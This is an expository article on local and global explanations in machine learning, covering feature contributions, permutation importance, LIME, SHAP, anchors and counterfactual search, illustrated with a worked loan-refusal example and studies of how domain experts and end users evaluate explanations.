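# Local explanations and feature importance for domain experts and end users

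## Terms, audiences and the question being asked

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that develops methods for giving people the reasons behind an AI system's output. Banks, hospitals and public agencies use machine-learning models to score people and cases, and many of these models do far too many calculations for a person to follow. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as one applicant's credit score. A global explanation summarises how the model behaves over all cases, often by ranking the inputs by how much the model relies on them. Published guidance tends to match each type of explanation to an audience. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, treats global explanations as mainly a concern for developers, validators and regulators, and local ones as a concern for customers. Such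 pairings depend on many assumptions about what people can do with an explanation.

### One refused application

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a man called Bob. The facts about him that the bank uses as inputs, such as his income and debts, are features. The model is the formula or program that turns these features into an output, using numbers that a computer has fitted to the records of earlier borrowers. Its output for Bob is a prediction, here a risk score of 0.58. The decision is what the bank does with that score. In the loan scenario of *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data-protection law, the bank grants credit only when the score is below 0.5. Bob's refusal therefore depends on both the score and the cut-off, which is not part of the model. He would have got the loan with a cut-off of 0.6, and explaining how the model reached 0.58 would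 not explain why the bank chose 0.5.

Bob wants to know why the bank refused him a loan and, even more, what he could change to get a different answer next time. The loan officer wants to check that the model's recommendation is justified, perhaps by looking at similar applicants and how they repaid. Others have questions about the system rather than Bob's case. The bank's executives want some assurance that the model generally uses sensible factors, a regulator wants to know whether the system as a whole complies with the law, and the developer wants to find out where the model is more and less confident in order to improve it. Most of these roles come from *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which describes a software toolkit built at IBM on the premise that these people need different methods.

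Anyone can read the answers directly from a small decision tree. Much larger models need a separate method, applied after training, which produces a post-hoc explanation. Many post-hoc methods alter the inputs, record how the output changes and summarise the pattern, without using the model's internals. The explanation is therefore an estimate and can misdescribe the model. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, Molnar makes this point about SHAP and LIME, the two most used methods for dividing a prediction among its features. Molnar also doubts that they are suitable for justification when the stakes are high.

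Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how, and they note that the US standards institute NIST reverses the two. Because these definitions conflict, it is safer to use "explanation" and state its scope and form.

### Scope and form

The terms "local" and "feature importance" describe different properties of an explanation, so one explanation can have both. "Local" refers to scope and means that the explanation covers one case rather than all of them. "Feature importance" refers to form and means that the explanation is a list of scores rather than a rule, an example or a statement of what would have to change for the outcome to be different.

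An invented model with two features makes this concrete. Let

risk score = 0.60 − 0.008 × income + 0.01 × debt,

with both amounts in thousands of pounds. The average applicant earns 40 and owes 15, which gives a score of 0.43. Bob earns 40 and owes 30, which gives 0.58. Compare him with the average one feature at a time: his income contributes nothing, because it is exactly average, and his debt contributes +0.15, which is the whole of the gap. For a linear model like this one, as Molnar points out, the subtraction already yields the Shapley values on which SHAP rests.

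Suppose that, across all applicants, incomes differ from the mean by 20 on average and debts by only 5. The average size of income's contribution is then 0.16 and that of debt's is 0.05, so income ranks first globally by more than three to one. The bank's executives would be right to conclude that the model relies mostly on income. But Bob would be badly misled if he took the same ranking as the reason for his own refusal.

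The form of an explanation also matters, even when its scope is fixed. Bob would have got the loan if he had owed less than 22,000 pounds. He would also have got it if he had earned more than 50,000, although his income contributed nothing to his score. These facts are compatible because the contributions compare Bob with the average applicant, while the counterfactual explanation compares him with a version of himself whom the bank would have approved. Both are local explanations of the same refusal, but a reader could draw different lessons from them.

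Scope and form vary independently, so the common types of explanation fill a grid.

| Form | Local (one case) | Global (all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | How far each feature moved Bob's score up or down | How much the model relies on each feature overall |
| Curves | How Bob's score would move as one feature changes | How the average score moves as one feature changes |
| Rules | A condition that fixes Bob's result whatever his other features | A short rule list or small tree that imitates the whole model |
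| Examples | Past applicants who resemble Bob | A handful of cases typical of the data |
| Counterfactuals | What would have to differ for Bob to get the loan | The changes that would reverse most refusals (uncommon) |

Some authorities distinguish the scope of an explanation from its form. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), an international technical specification, treats the expertise of the audience, the scope of the information and the form of the explanation as separate properties. Arya and colleagues sort methods first by scope and then by form, but their categories are so broad that SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals are all grouped together as local explanations in terms of features.

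Everyday usage is looser, partly because the same tool can explain a single prediction or the model as a whole. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe SHAP as a way to attribute a single prediction to its inputs, but also suggest that a bank supervisor could use it to find which factors contributed most to applicants' scores in general. An analyst who reports "SHAP feature importance" may mean either. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021), an experiment on AI-assisted decisions, avoided the ambiguity by testing "feature importance" and "feature contribution" as separate treatments. From here on, a feature contribution is a feature's signed score for a single prediction, and global feature importance is its score for the model as a whole.

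The form of explanation a person needs depends on their question. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe a bank of more than 50 such questions, which researchers drew up after interviewing 20 designers about 16 applications. Its nine categories include "why not" (why the prediction differed from the expected outcome) and "how to be that" (what to change to get a different prediction). Bob might well ask both about the same refusal. Feature contributions partly answer the first, but he needs a counterfactual for the second.

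### Who receives the explanation

A domain expert is someone skilled in the subject of the decision, such as a doctor or a fraud analyst, who need not know any machine learning. An end user is a person without expert knowledge who uses a model's output or is affected by it. An end user whom the model scores, like Bob, is more precisely called a decision subject. The word "user" alone is too broad. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) puts the employee who operates an insurer's pricing tool, the insurer's director and the client who wants a policy into one community of users, although the three have little in common beyond not having built the system.

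Domain expertise and the ability to interpret an explanation are also separate skills. A cardiologist can recognise an alarming blood-pressure reading without knowing what baseline a feature contribution compares it with. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) places the problem at the point where an engineer hands over the results. The engineer delivers a ranked list of influential variables and believes it is all the recipient needs. The clinician or road-safety manager who receives it wants to know why one variable outranks another, how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention, and whether the data are trustworthy in all conditions, none of which a ranking can show. The engineer can read the plot easily but lacks the background to notice when the order makes no medical sense.

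What a person knows should also be treated separately from the job they do. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh and colleagues, 2021) objects to schemes that infer people's knowledge from their jobs. For example, developers want detail about individual cases because they debug models, but an auditor may want the same detail without having a developer's training.

A reader's job determines what they can do with an explanation. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the operator, who feeds a system and receives its output, from the executor, who makes the decision. In its loan example, the staff who meet the applicant are only operators, because senior employees have already fixed the rule that turns scores into decisions. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) uses the same example, but its executors are back-office employees who weigh the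 output and decide whether to accept an application. The difference matters because employees with discretion can overrule the model when its reasons look wrong, whereas the others can only read those reasons out to the applicant. The line is harder to draw in medicine, where Tomsett and colleagues admit they disagreed over whether the doctor or the patient is the executor. People also adopt the viewpoints of roles other than their own, as Hoffman and colleagues found in interviews cited by *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025).

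Interests can also conflict. Bob wants to learn how to lower his score, but the lender may fear that applicants who know too much will manipulate their scores.

Researchers have mostly studied people without relevant expertise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used novices. Findings about "users" in this literature are usually about members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for a small fee, and may not apply to an experienced loan officer.

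### What studies measure

Whether an explanation "works" depends on which outcome the experimenter measures. Satisfaction is whether people say in a questionnaire that they liked the explanation, found it helpful or trust the system more. Understanding is most easily scored as the ability to predict the model's output. Reliance is whether people follow the model's advice. Decision accuracy is how often they reach the right answer when they have the model and its explanation. Recourse is a decision subject's ability to get a better decision by changing something within their control.

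The term "reliance" needs the most care. Raees and Papangelis distinguish it from trust because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. A person may distrust a system and have to use it anyway. However, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) defines reliance as a willingness to hand control to the machine, which is closer to an attitude. More reliance is not better in itself, because people can follow a model's advice when it is wrong (over-reliance) as well as reject it when it is right (under-reliance).

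An experimenter can tell these apart by asking for an answer before showing the advice and again afterwards. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) uses two such measures: the share of cases in which people who were initially wrong switched to the model's correct advice, and the share in which people who were initially right kept their answer despite its incorrect advice. Someone who always agrees with the model scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, a difference that a count of agreements would miss.

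Recourse differs from the rest because it is for the person whom the model scores, not for someone deciding with the model's help. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, relays a list of evaluation categories that includes mental models, satisfaction, trust, reliance and human-AI task performance, but not recourse.

Readers can like an explanation that gives them no information, and an explanation can help them predict a model's output without helping them notice when the model is wrong. Recourse also depends on facts outside the explanation, such as whether Bob can actually pay off 8,000 pounds and whether the bank will still use the same model and cut-off when he reapplies.

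Experimental evidence supports the first of these gaps. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to claim their Social Security pension. After each practice question, one group read a real reason (a long lifespan favours filing later, for example), one read an empty restatement of the answer, and one read nothing. In a later test without help, the group given real reasons missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the group given empty restatements. Yet the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and people given real reasons earned significantly higher bonuses than those given no explanation but did not have a significantly lower average error. The result is therefore stronger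 evidence against satisfaction questionnaires than for any particular explanation method.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that how well people predicted an AI's answers did not show how well they made decisions with its help. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients. It explained its answer with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. When 183 people had to predict the AI's answer, they were right 64% of the time with either explanation, and most preferred the similar meals. In a second experiment, people had to judge the meals for themselves, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation. Most of these 65 preferred the ingredient lists, but when the AI was wrong, they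 answered correctly in only 48% of cases with the lists, compared with 63% with similar meals. Across all the meals they were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw the AI's recommendations without explanations, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation.

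## How local and global explanations are computed

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) uses the term model-agnostic for post-hoc methods that work on any kind of model. These methods differ in which inputs they alter, what they compare a case with and what they report, so two people can get different but equally correct explanations of the same model.

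### Permutation importance and partial dependence

Permutation importance is a global method. It measures how much worse a model predicts when one feature no longer carries any information. The analyst needs records with known outcomes, such as old loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and first measures the model's average error on them. The next step is to shuffle one column, say income, so that each borrower keeps everything else but receives some other borrower's income. The analyst then measures the error again and calculates

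reliance on income = average error with shuffled incomes ÷ average error with real incomes.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) measures how much a model relies on income by dividing its error when incomes are swapped between borrowers by its original error. A value of 2 means the error doubles, and a value of 1 means the model does not rely on income at all. Some analysts use the difference between the two errors instead. The idea comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who shuffled the column once at random. Fisher and colleagues average over every possible pairing of one borrower's income with another's remaining features, so the result does not depend on a single random shuffle.

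The result describes one model, and another model that predicts equally well may rely on different features. A bank manager who sees that a model barely relies on income therefore can't conclude that income has little to do with repayment. To address this, Fisher and colleagues also calculate the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a chosen benchmark. They applied this to COMPAS, a commercial reoffending score whose formula is secret, and concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not its dominant factors.

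Permutation importance doesn't show whether the score rises or falls as a feature increases, but a partial dependence plot does. To draw one for income, the software sets every applicant's income to £20,000 and averages the scores, repeats this at £30,000 and so on, and plots the averages as a curve. Fisher and colleagues warn that these plots are hard to interpret when features interact. For example, if extra income lowers the risk score for employees and raises it for the self-employed, the average curve may be flat.

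### LIME

LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, rests on the idea that a complicated model may be close to a straight line in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Generate many altered versions of the case. For a document, the software removes words at random.
2. Run the model on each version and record its output.
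3. Weight each version by its nearness to the original.
4. Fit a short linear formula to the weighted outputs and report its coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, if f is the model, x the case and z an altered version, LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

Σ w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), where w(z) = exp(−distance(x, z)² ÷ σ²).

The first term penalises differences between g and the model, especially close to the case. The second, Ω, penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to rule out any formula with more than K features. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they choose features with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 altered versions of the case, explaining one prediction from a model of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds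 on a laptop.

In an example from the LIME paper, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer who sees this explanation can strip the headers and retrain the model.

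Someone has to choose the width σ, which determines how far the neighbourhood extends. Suppose a lender's model lowers the risk score by 0.15 for incomes of £50,000 or more and otherwise ignores income. Bob, who earns £40,000, asks for an explanation. If σ is so small that only incomes within about £1,000 of his carry any weight, income gets a coefficient of almost zero. A larger σ gives weight to versions of Bob who earn more than £50,000, so income appears to lower his risk. Both results are correct for their neighbourhoods, but Bob would act differently on each.

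LIME also generates the altered versions randomly, so a second run can produce different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear formula will be faithful if the model's output curves sharply even near the case. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered versions and showing the reader the result.

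### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat a model's features as the players. The payout is the difference between the model's prediction for the case being explained and its average prediction, which they call the base value.

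The calculation brings in the applicant's features one at a time. Let v(S) be the average prediction when the features in the set S have the applicant's own values and the others vary as they do in the population. When feature i joins, v changes, and the change is i's contribution for that order of arrival. A different order may give a different change, so the Shapley value is the average over all orders. With d features,

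φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The factorials give the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i.

The order matters when features interact. Suppose the risk score is 0.60 for people with both high debt and irregular pay, and 0.20 for everyone else. Half of all applicants have high debt, half have irregular pay, and the two are independent, so the average score is 0.30. An applicant with both wants to know why she scored 0.60. Fixing her high debt first raises the average from 0.30 to 0.40, and adding her irregular pay raises it to 0.60. In this order, debt contributes 0.10 and pay 0.20. In the opposite order, debt contributes 0.20 and pay 0.10. Each feature's Shapley value is the average over the two orders, 0.15, and the two values add up to the 0.30 difference between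 her score and the average.

Paying off her debt would lower her score by 0.40, to 0.20, because the penalty applies only to people with both problems, but she might conclude that the drop would be only 0.15. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, concede that one number per feature mixes a feature's own effect with its interactions. Their alternative, SHAP interaction values, replaces the list with a matrix. In this example, the matrix would give each feature 0.10 on its own and split another 0.10 between them for their interaction. The matrix is more informative, but with 20 features the reader would have to interpret 20 separate effects and 190 pairs.

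Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP with a theorem that Shapley values are the only way to explain a prediction as a sum of one score per feature while satisfying three properties. The scores add up to the model's output (local accuracy), an absent feature scores zero (missingness), and if the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same, that feature's score doesn't fall (consistency). These requirements are sensible for dividing credit, but none of them concerns what would change the decision, and SHAP can mislead a reader who uses it to find that out.

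The formula also demands a great deal of computation, because 20 features form more than a million sets. Kernel SHAP estimates the answer with a LIME-style regression. It switches features on and off, and weights each combination that has s of the M features switched on by

(M − 1) ÷ [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and no complexity penalty the regression coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, whereas LIME's usual weights give no such guarantee. The weights are largest for combinations that contain almost none or almost all of the features, since these isolate the effect of a single feature best.

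Lundberg and colleagues found a much faster exact method for models built from decision trees. They tested it on medical data, including a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features. They estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain that dataset's predictions with low variance, and over three years for the interaction values.

Any version of SHAP needs a rule for how the other features vary when some of an applicant's features are held fixed. One option is to draw their values from people who resemble the applicant in the fixed features. The other is to draw them from everybody. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, note that most software uses the second option because it is easier. The model then scores people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30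 years at the same employer, and its outputs for them affect the explanation of a real applicant.

### From local contributions to a global ranking

To turn SHAP contributions into a global ranking, the software calculates every feature's contribution for each of n people, drops the signs and takes the average:

global importance of feature i = (1 ÷ n) × Σ |φᵢ|.

It has to drop the signs because positive and negative contributions would otherwise tend to cancel.

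A linear credit score, on which higher is better, might add 8 points for every £10,000 of income and subtract 60 for a recent default. In this example, half of the applicants earn £10,000 more than the mean and half earn £10,000 less, 5% have a recent default, and the two features are independent. As with Bob's score, a feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the mean. Income therefore contributes +8 or −8. Defaults lower the average score by 3 points (5% of 60), so an applicant without one gets +3 and an applicant with one gets −57.

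The average size of income's contribution is 8, and for default it is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 57 = 5.7. Income therefore ranks first, even though a recent default matters about seven times as much as income for anyone who has one. Other summaries of the same model reverse the order.

| Summary over all applicants | Income | Recent default |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute contribution | 8 | 5.7 |
| Highest minus lowest contribution | 16 | 60 |
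| Share of applicants for whom it is the larger contribution | 95% | 5% |
| Squared error added by shuffling the feature | 128 | 342 |

The last row is permutation importance in its difference form, assuming the score is right on average for every kind of applicant. Shuffling changes an applicant's income half the time, which moves the score by 16 points, and their default status 9.5% of the time, which moves it by 60 points. Default ranks first because squaring the errors gives more weight to the rare, large changes. All four rows are correct, but a manager who sees only one bar chart can't tell that the choice of summary determined which feature ranked first.

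Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) make this objection with real data in *Summarize with Caution*. They argue that an average discards information, is sensitive to outliers and can hide how a model treats a particular group. One of their models used US census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain ranked third by average absolute contribution, but it was among the three largest contributions for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower average (0.43, against capital gain's 0.73) but were in the top three for 34% of people. Capital loss ranked eighth by average but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses.

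Okeson and colleagues propose showing several rankings side by side: the average, the full range, the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and how often a feature is in a person's top three. The percentile range can change sharply with a small change in the data. In the credit example, it would be 60 if slightly more than 5% of applicants had a default, but zero if slightly fewer did. They admit that the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

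They also interviewed ten developers, nine of whom had used SHAP, about how they use such rankings. All ten relied on the standard ranking somewhere in their work, and some already knew that it could miss rare but influential features. Seven came back for a second interview, where each examined a model with the standard ranking alone and then with all four rankings. They described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside the field and how they would start debugging it.

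Five of the seven looked for features on which the rankings disagreed and investigated them. One used the top-three ranking to find patients recorded with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, an unrealistic reading that probably meant missing or mistyped values. The extra rankings also made people less sure of their first answers, as the researchers had hoped. But several worried about how long comparing the rankings would take, and one said that developers in industry might skip it when they were busy.

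This is reasonable evidence that one ranking leaves experienced developers too confident, but weaker evidence that four rankings improve their understanding, because the researchers did not score answers for accuracy and everyone saw the standard ranking first. They also did not interview people who are only given these charts, such as clinicians or managers.

Instead of averaging, Lundberg and colleagues plot each person's contribution as a separate dot, which keeps rare large effects visible. Using their methods on survey data from 14,407 people, they found risk factors that greatly raised the predicted risk of death but affected few people. Okeson and colleagues accept that these plots contain more detail, but point out that nobody can compare hundreds of them.

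A low rank can also mislead. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a model whose output clearly depends on a feature, although that feature's SHAP value is zero for every case that can occur. The value is zero because the model's outputs for the impossible cases described earlier cancel the feature's effect on the real ones. This example was deliberately constructed, so it does not show how often the problem arises in practice. Their remedy, which takes little computation, is to shuffle every column of the data independently before running SHAP. They proved that a feature with a near-zero average SHAP value can then be dropped with little effect on the predictions.

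### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that is enough, almost by itself, to fix the model's output for a case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, developed it partly because readers of a LIME explanation cannot see how far from the original case it still applies. They judge a rule A for a case x by two quantities:

precision = the probability that the model gives z the same output as x, if z satisfies A

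coverage = the probability that a randomly altered case z satisfies A.

The search aims to find the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision is at least 0.95. It starts with an empty rule, which covers everything, and tries adding each condition that is true of the case, such as "debt is at least £22,000". For each candidate rule, it holds the rule's conditions fixed, varies the other features and counts how often the output stays the same. It keeps the ten most precise candidates and extends each by another condition. Adding conditions generally raises precision and reduces coverage, so the rule shifts from general to specific, as *MAnchors* (2025) describes. To save time, the software takes more samples only where it is still unclear which candidates are better.

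For Bob, whose risk score was 0.60 − 0.008 × income + 0.01 × debt, one such rule is "income at most £40,000 and debt at least £22,000". Everyone who satisfies it scores at least 0.50, and the bank refuses them. Income is part of the rule even though its SHAP contribution for Bob was zero, because a high enough income would have brought his score below 0.50 despite his debt.

In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests on loans from the website Lending Club, one anchor for a predicted bad loan was a FICO credit score of 649 or less. For a middling score, the rule also included the loan amount. A typical anchor for this model applied to 28.4% of new loans and gave the right output for 99.3% of them. Coverage was only 1.1% for a neural network that predicted reoffending.

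Anchors are least useful near the cut-off. The model gave one man in the census data a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his race, sex, age band and occupation. Such a rule does little more than describe him. This is a serious drawback for lending, because a small change would often be enough to alter the decision for the applicants closest to the cut-off.

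### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the inputs that produces a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, noticed that software can do this with the same tools that train a model. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the model, whereas the search keeps the model fixed and adjusts the data. Starting from the case x, it looks for an altered case x′ that minimises

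λ × [f(x′) − target]² + distance(x, x′).

The first term pulls the output towards the target value, and the second keeps x′ close to x. The software solves the problem repeatedly, with a larger λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target. It also starts from several random points, because a single search can settle on a poor solution. The different solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

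The advice in a counterfactual explanation depends largely on how distance is defined. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people differ on it, and add up the results. Minimizing this sum tends to change only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose the deviation is £20,000 for income and £5,000 for debt. Bob needs to earn just over £10,000 more or owe just over £8,000 less. The first change has a distance of 0.5 and the second 1.6, so the search recommends a higher income. The distance for income is smaller because incomes vary more than debts among applicants. It doesn't measure whether Bob would find it easier to get a raise or reduce his debt.

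Wachter and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. They searched for changes to each student's data that would give an average prediction. For one Black student with an earlier grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the search using ordinary squared distance raised the grade average to 5.3 and the exam score to 28.9, and changed the student's race to white. With the scaled distance, the grade average stayed at 3.3 and the exam score rose to 33.5, but the race still changed to white.

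This result shows that the model used race. However, a counterfactual that leaves out race does not show that the model didn't use it. The counterfactuals for white students did not include race, although the same model had scored them. A counterfactual lists one set of changes that would be enough to change the decision, and the features it omits may still have affected that decision.

One suggestion may be of no use to the person who receives it, so Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, search for several at once. Their tool, DiCE, finds k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ that minimise

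average loss(f(cᵢ), target) + λ₁ × average distance(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × diversity(c₁, …, cₖ).

Diversity is the determinant of a table whose entries are 1 ÷ (1 + the distance between two counterfactuals). The determinant is close to zero when two suggestions are nearly the same and grows as the suggestions become more different. A large λ₂ gives more varied suggestions, but they require bigger changes. DiCE also stops penalising a counterfactual once it is safely past the cut-off, because Bob needs only an approval.

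CFNOW, which *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) reviews alongside DiCE, first finds any change to a case that reverses the result, then refines the changed case to bring it closer to the original.

### What the outputs leave out

To act on an explanation, a reader needs to know in which direction a feature shifts the result, how much the feature would have to change to alter the result, and whether its effect depends on other features. Most explanations provide only some of this information.

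| Output | Direction | Size of change needed | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Not given | Not given | Included in the score but not visible |
| Average absolute SHAP | Not given | Not given | Included in the score but not visible |
| Partial dependence | Given for the average person | Not given for any one person | Averaged away |
| LIME | Given near the case | Reliable only if the model stays nearly linear up to the cut-off | Not given |
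| SHAP contributions | Given relative to the average person | Not given | Divided among the features |
| Anchor | Given only as the side of a threshold | Not given, since breaking the rule may not change the result | Visible as joint conditions |
| Counterfactual | Given for the features that change | Given | Visible only for the combination shown |

The sign of a SHAP contribution is easy to misread because, as with Bob's income, it does not show how the prediction would change if the feature's value rose.

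No formula in the table accounts for whether a person can change a feature. Mothilal and colleagues point out that the most important feature may be one nobody can change, such as race, and that changing it might not reverse the decision anyway. Counterfactuals have the same weakness unless someone limits the changes allowed. When Wachter and colleagues applied their search to a diabetes model, they found the insulin reading that would have given one woman a risk score of 0.51, but patients cannot simply choose their insulin level.

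DiCE lets users choose which features may change and set a permitted range for each, such as an income of no more than $200,000. But it changes features independently, so it may suggest that an applicant gain a degree and become younger. Mothilal and colleagues remove such suggestions afterwards using rules about cause and effect, which a person has to write. Responsiveness scores, a newer alternative, measure how many of the changes a person could make would reverse the decision.

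## Published advice on which explanation to give whom

Published advice on which explanations an organisation should show its staff and customers usually starts from the person's role. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Process Mining* (Mehdiyev and Fettke, 2020) gives a very explicit version of the rule that experts should get local explanations and managers global ones. Process mining is the analysis of the logs that a company's software keeps as an order or complaint moves from step to step. Mehdiyev and Fettke wanted to explain models that use these logs to predict how an unfinished case will turn out.

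### Four audiences

Their advice consists of four scenarios.

| Audience | Purpose | Recommended explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts with little machine-learning background | Justify the model's output for one case | Local, post-hoc |
| Process owners, the managers responsible for a whole process | Make strategic decisions about processes, products or services | Global, post-hoc |
| Process and data scientists | Make the model more accurate | Intrinsic, meaning read off the model itself |
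| Supervisory boards and regulators | Check compliance and fairness | All outputs first, then individual decisions |

The choice of explanation depends on the purpose as much as the audience. In this scheme, a domain expert gets a local explanation because she is justifying one output. If she had a different purpose, a different row of the table could apply. Mehdiyev and Fettke call the scenarios illustrative and say that a combination of explanations is often better than one. They do not follow the table strictly themselves, since their local method is for domain experts "or process owners".

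The recommendation for domain experts rests on three premises:

- Experts judge single cases.
- They want to justify the model's output for the case in front of them.
- They have little interest in the model's inner workings and little ability to follow them.

If experts look at only one case at a time, the explanation should be local, because a summary of all cases would distract them. If they do not care about the model's internals, a separate method can produce the explanation afterwards. Neither condition determines the explanation's form, which could be a rule, a list of feature contributions or a set of similar cases.

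Mehdiyev and Fettke present no evidence from experts for any of this. Their closest evidence is a finding that novice users of expert systems, an older kind of AI program, preferred a justification to a long trace of the program's reasoning. But a doctor is a novice only in machine learning, and may want far more detail about the medical side of a prediction than a beginner would.

Justification is also a doubtful goal. Mehdiyev and Fettke describe the aim as ratification, meaning increasing the user's trust in the system. But an expert checking a recommendation needs an explanation that looks different when the model is wrong. If it is equally convincing for good and bad predictions, it will encourage over-reliance, and the expert may still be quite satisfied with it. Trials with doctors and analysts have looked for this over-reliance.

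### A local method for a service desk

Mehdiyev and Fettke developed their method using a log from Volvo IT Belgium. The company wanted its first-line staff to resolve most IT incidents, but managers had noticed that staff were passing easy ones to specialists, a practice known as "push-to-front". They trained a neural network to predict which incidents would be passed on this way, and it achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

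To explain a prediction, the method works in four steps:

1. Run the incidents in a held-out fifth of the data through the network, and record the numbers in its last hidden layer, just before the output.
2. Group incidents with similar numbers. This produced 27 clusters.
3. In each cluster, fit a small decision tree that predicts the network's score from the original features.
4. Show the expert the path that the incident takes through its cluster's tree, written as a rule.

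The clusters are meant to avoid LIME's instability by using real incidents as neighbours rather than randomly altered ones. Grouping them by the hidden layer rather than by the original features puts together incidents that the network represents similarly, even if they look different to a person.

One incident had a score of 0.290, far below the cut-off of 0.9119, so the network predicted push-to-front. The incident's tree gave 0.267. Its rule had four conditions: the incident had medium impact, it had started more than 169 seconds earlier, less than 376 seconds had passed since the previous event, and one status change was missing from its log. A service engineer would understand each condition but might not see why 169 seconds should matter. The expert also sees that the rule has a confidence of 0.60. Mehdiyev and Fettke added this figure because an earlier study had found that it makes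 rules more plausible, which is different from helping people notice bad rules.

The evaluation measured the quality of the models. In this incident's cluster, the tree accounted for 91% of the variation in the network's scores, and the 27 clusters accounted for 91.5% of the variation in the data the method grouped. Nobody at Volvo used the explanations. Mehdiyev and Fettke expect the explanations to increase trust but leave user studies to later work, so their results do not test the premises about experts.

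The case also doesn't illustrate the need for local explanations well. Volvo's managers wanted to know why staff passed on so many incidents, which is a question about the whole process. All the incidents in a cluster also share one tree, so each explanation covers a type of incident rather than a single one. A manager who read all 27 trees would have something close to a global explanation.

### Choosing by question or by role

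*AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2020) uses a small decision tree to choose among the methods in IBM's toolkit, regardless of the person's job. The branches depend on whether the person wants to understand the data or the model, whether they want to understand one output or the model's overall behaviour, and whether the model can be simple enough to read directly or needs a post-hoc explanation. Each path ends in a list of suitable methods, or in a question mark where the toolkit has none.

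The credit tutorial that accompanies the AI Explainability 360 toolkit is again organized by role and follows three people. It uses data on 10,459 applications for home-equity credit lines, published by the credit-scoring company FICO.

The data scientist gets rules for the whole model. The simplest version predicts repayment trouble for anyone whose external risk score is 72 or less (higher is better), and for anyone whose score is 75 or less and who has at most 17 accounts in good standing. It was right for 69.7% of new applicants. A longer model that adds up 36 weighted terms was right for 72.6%.

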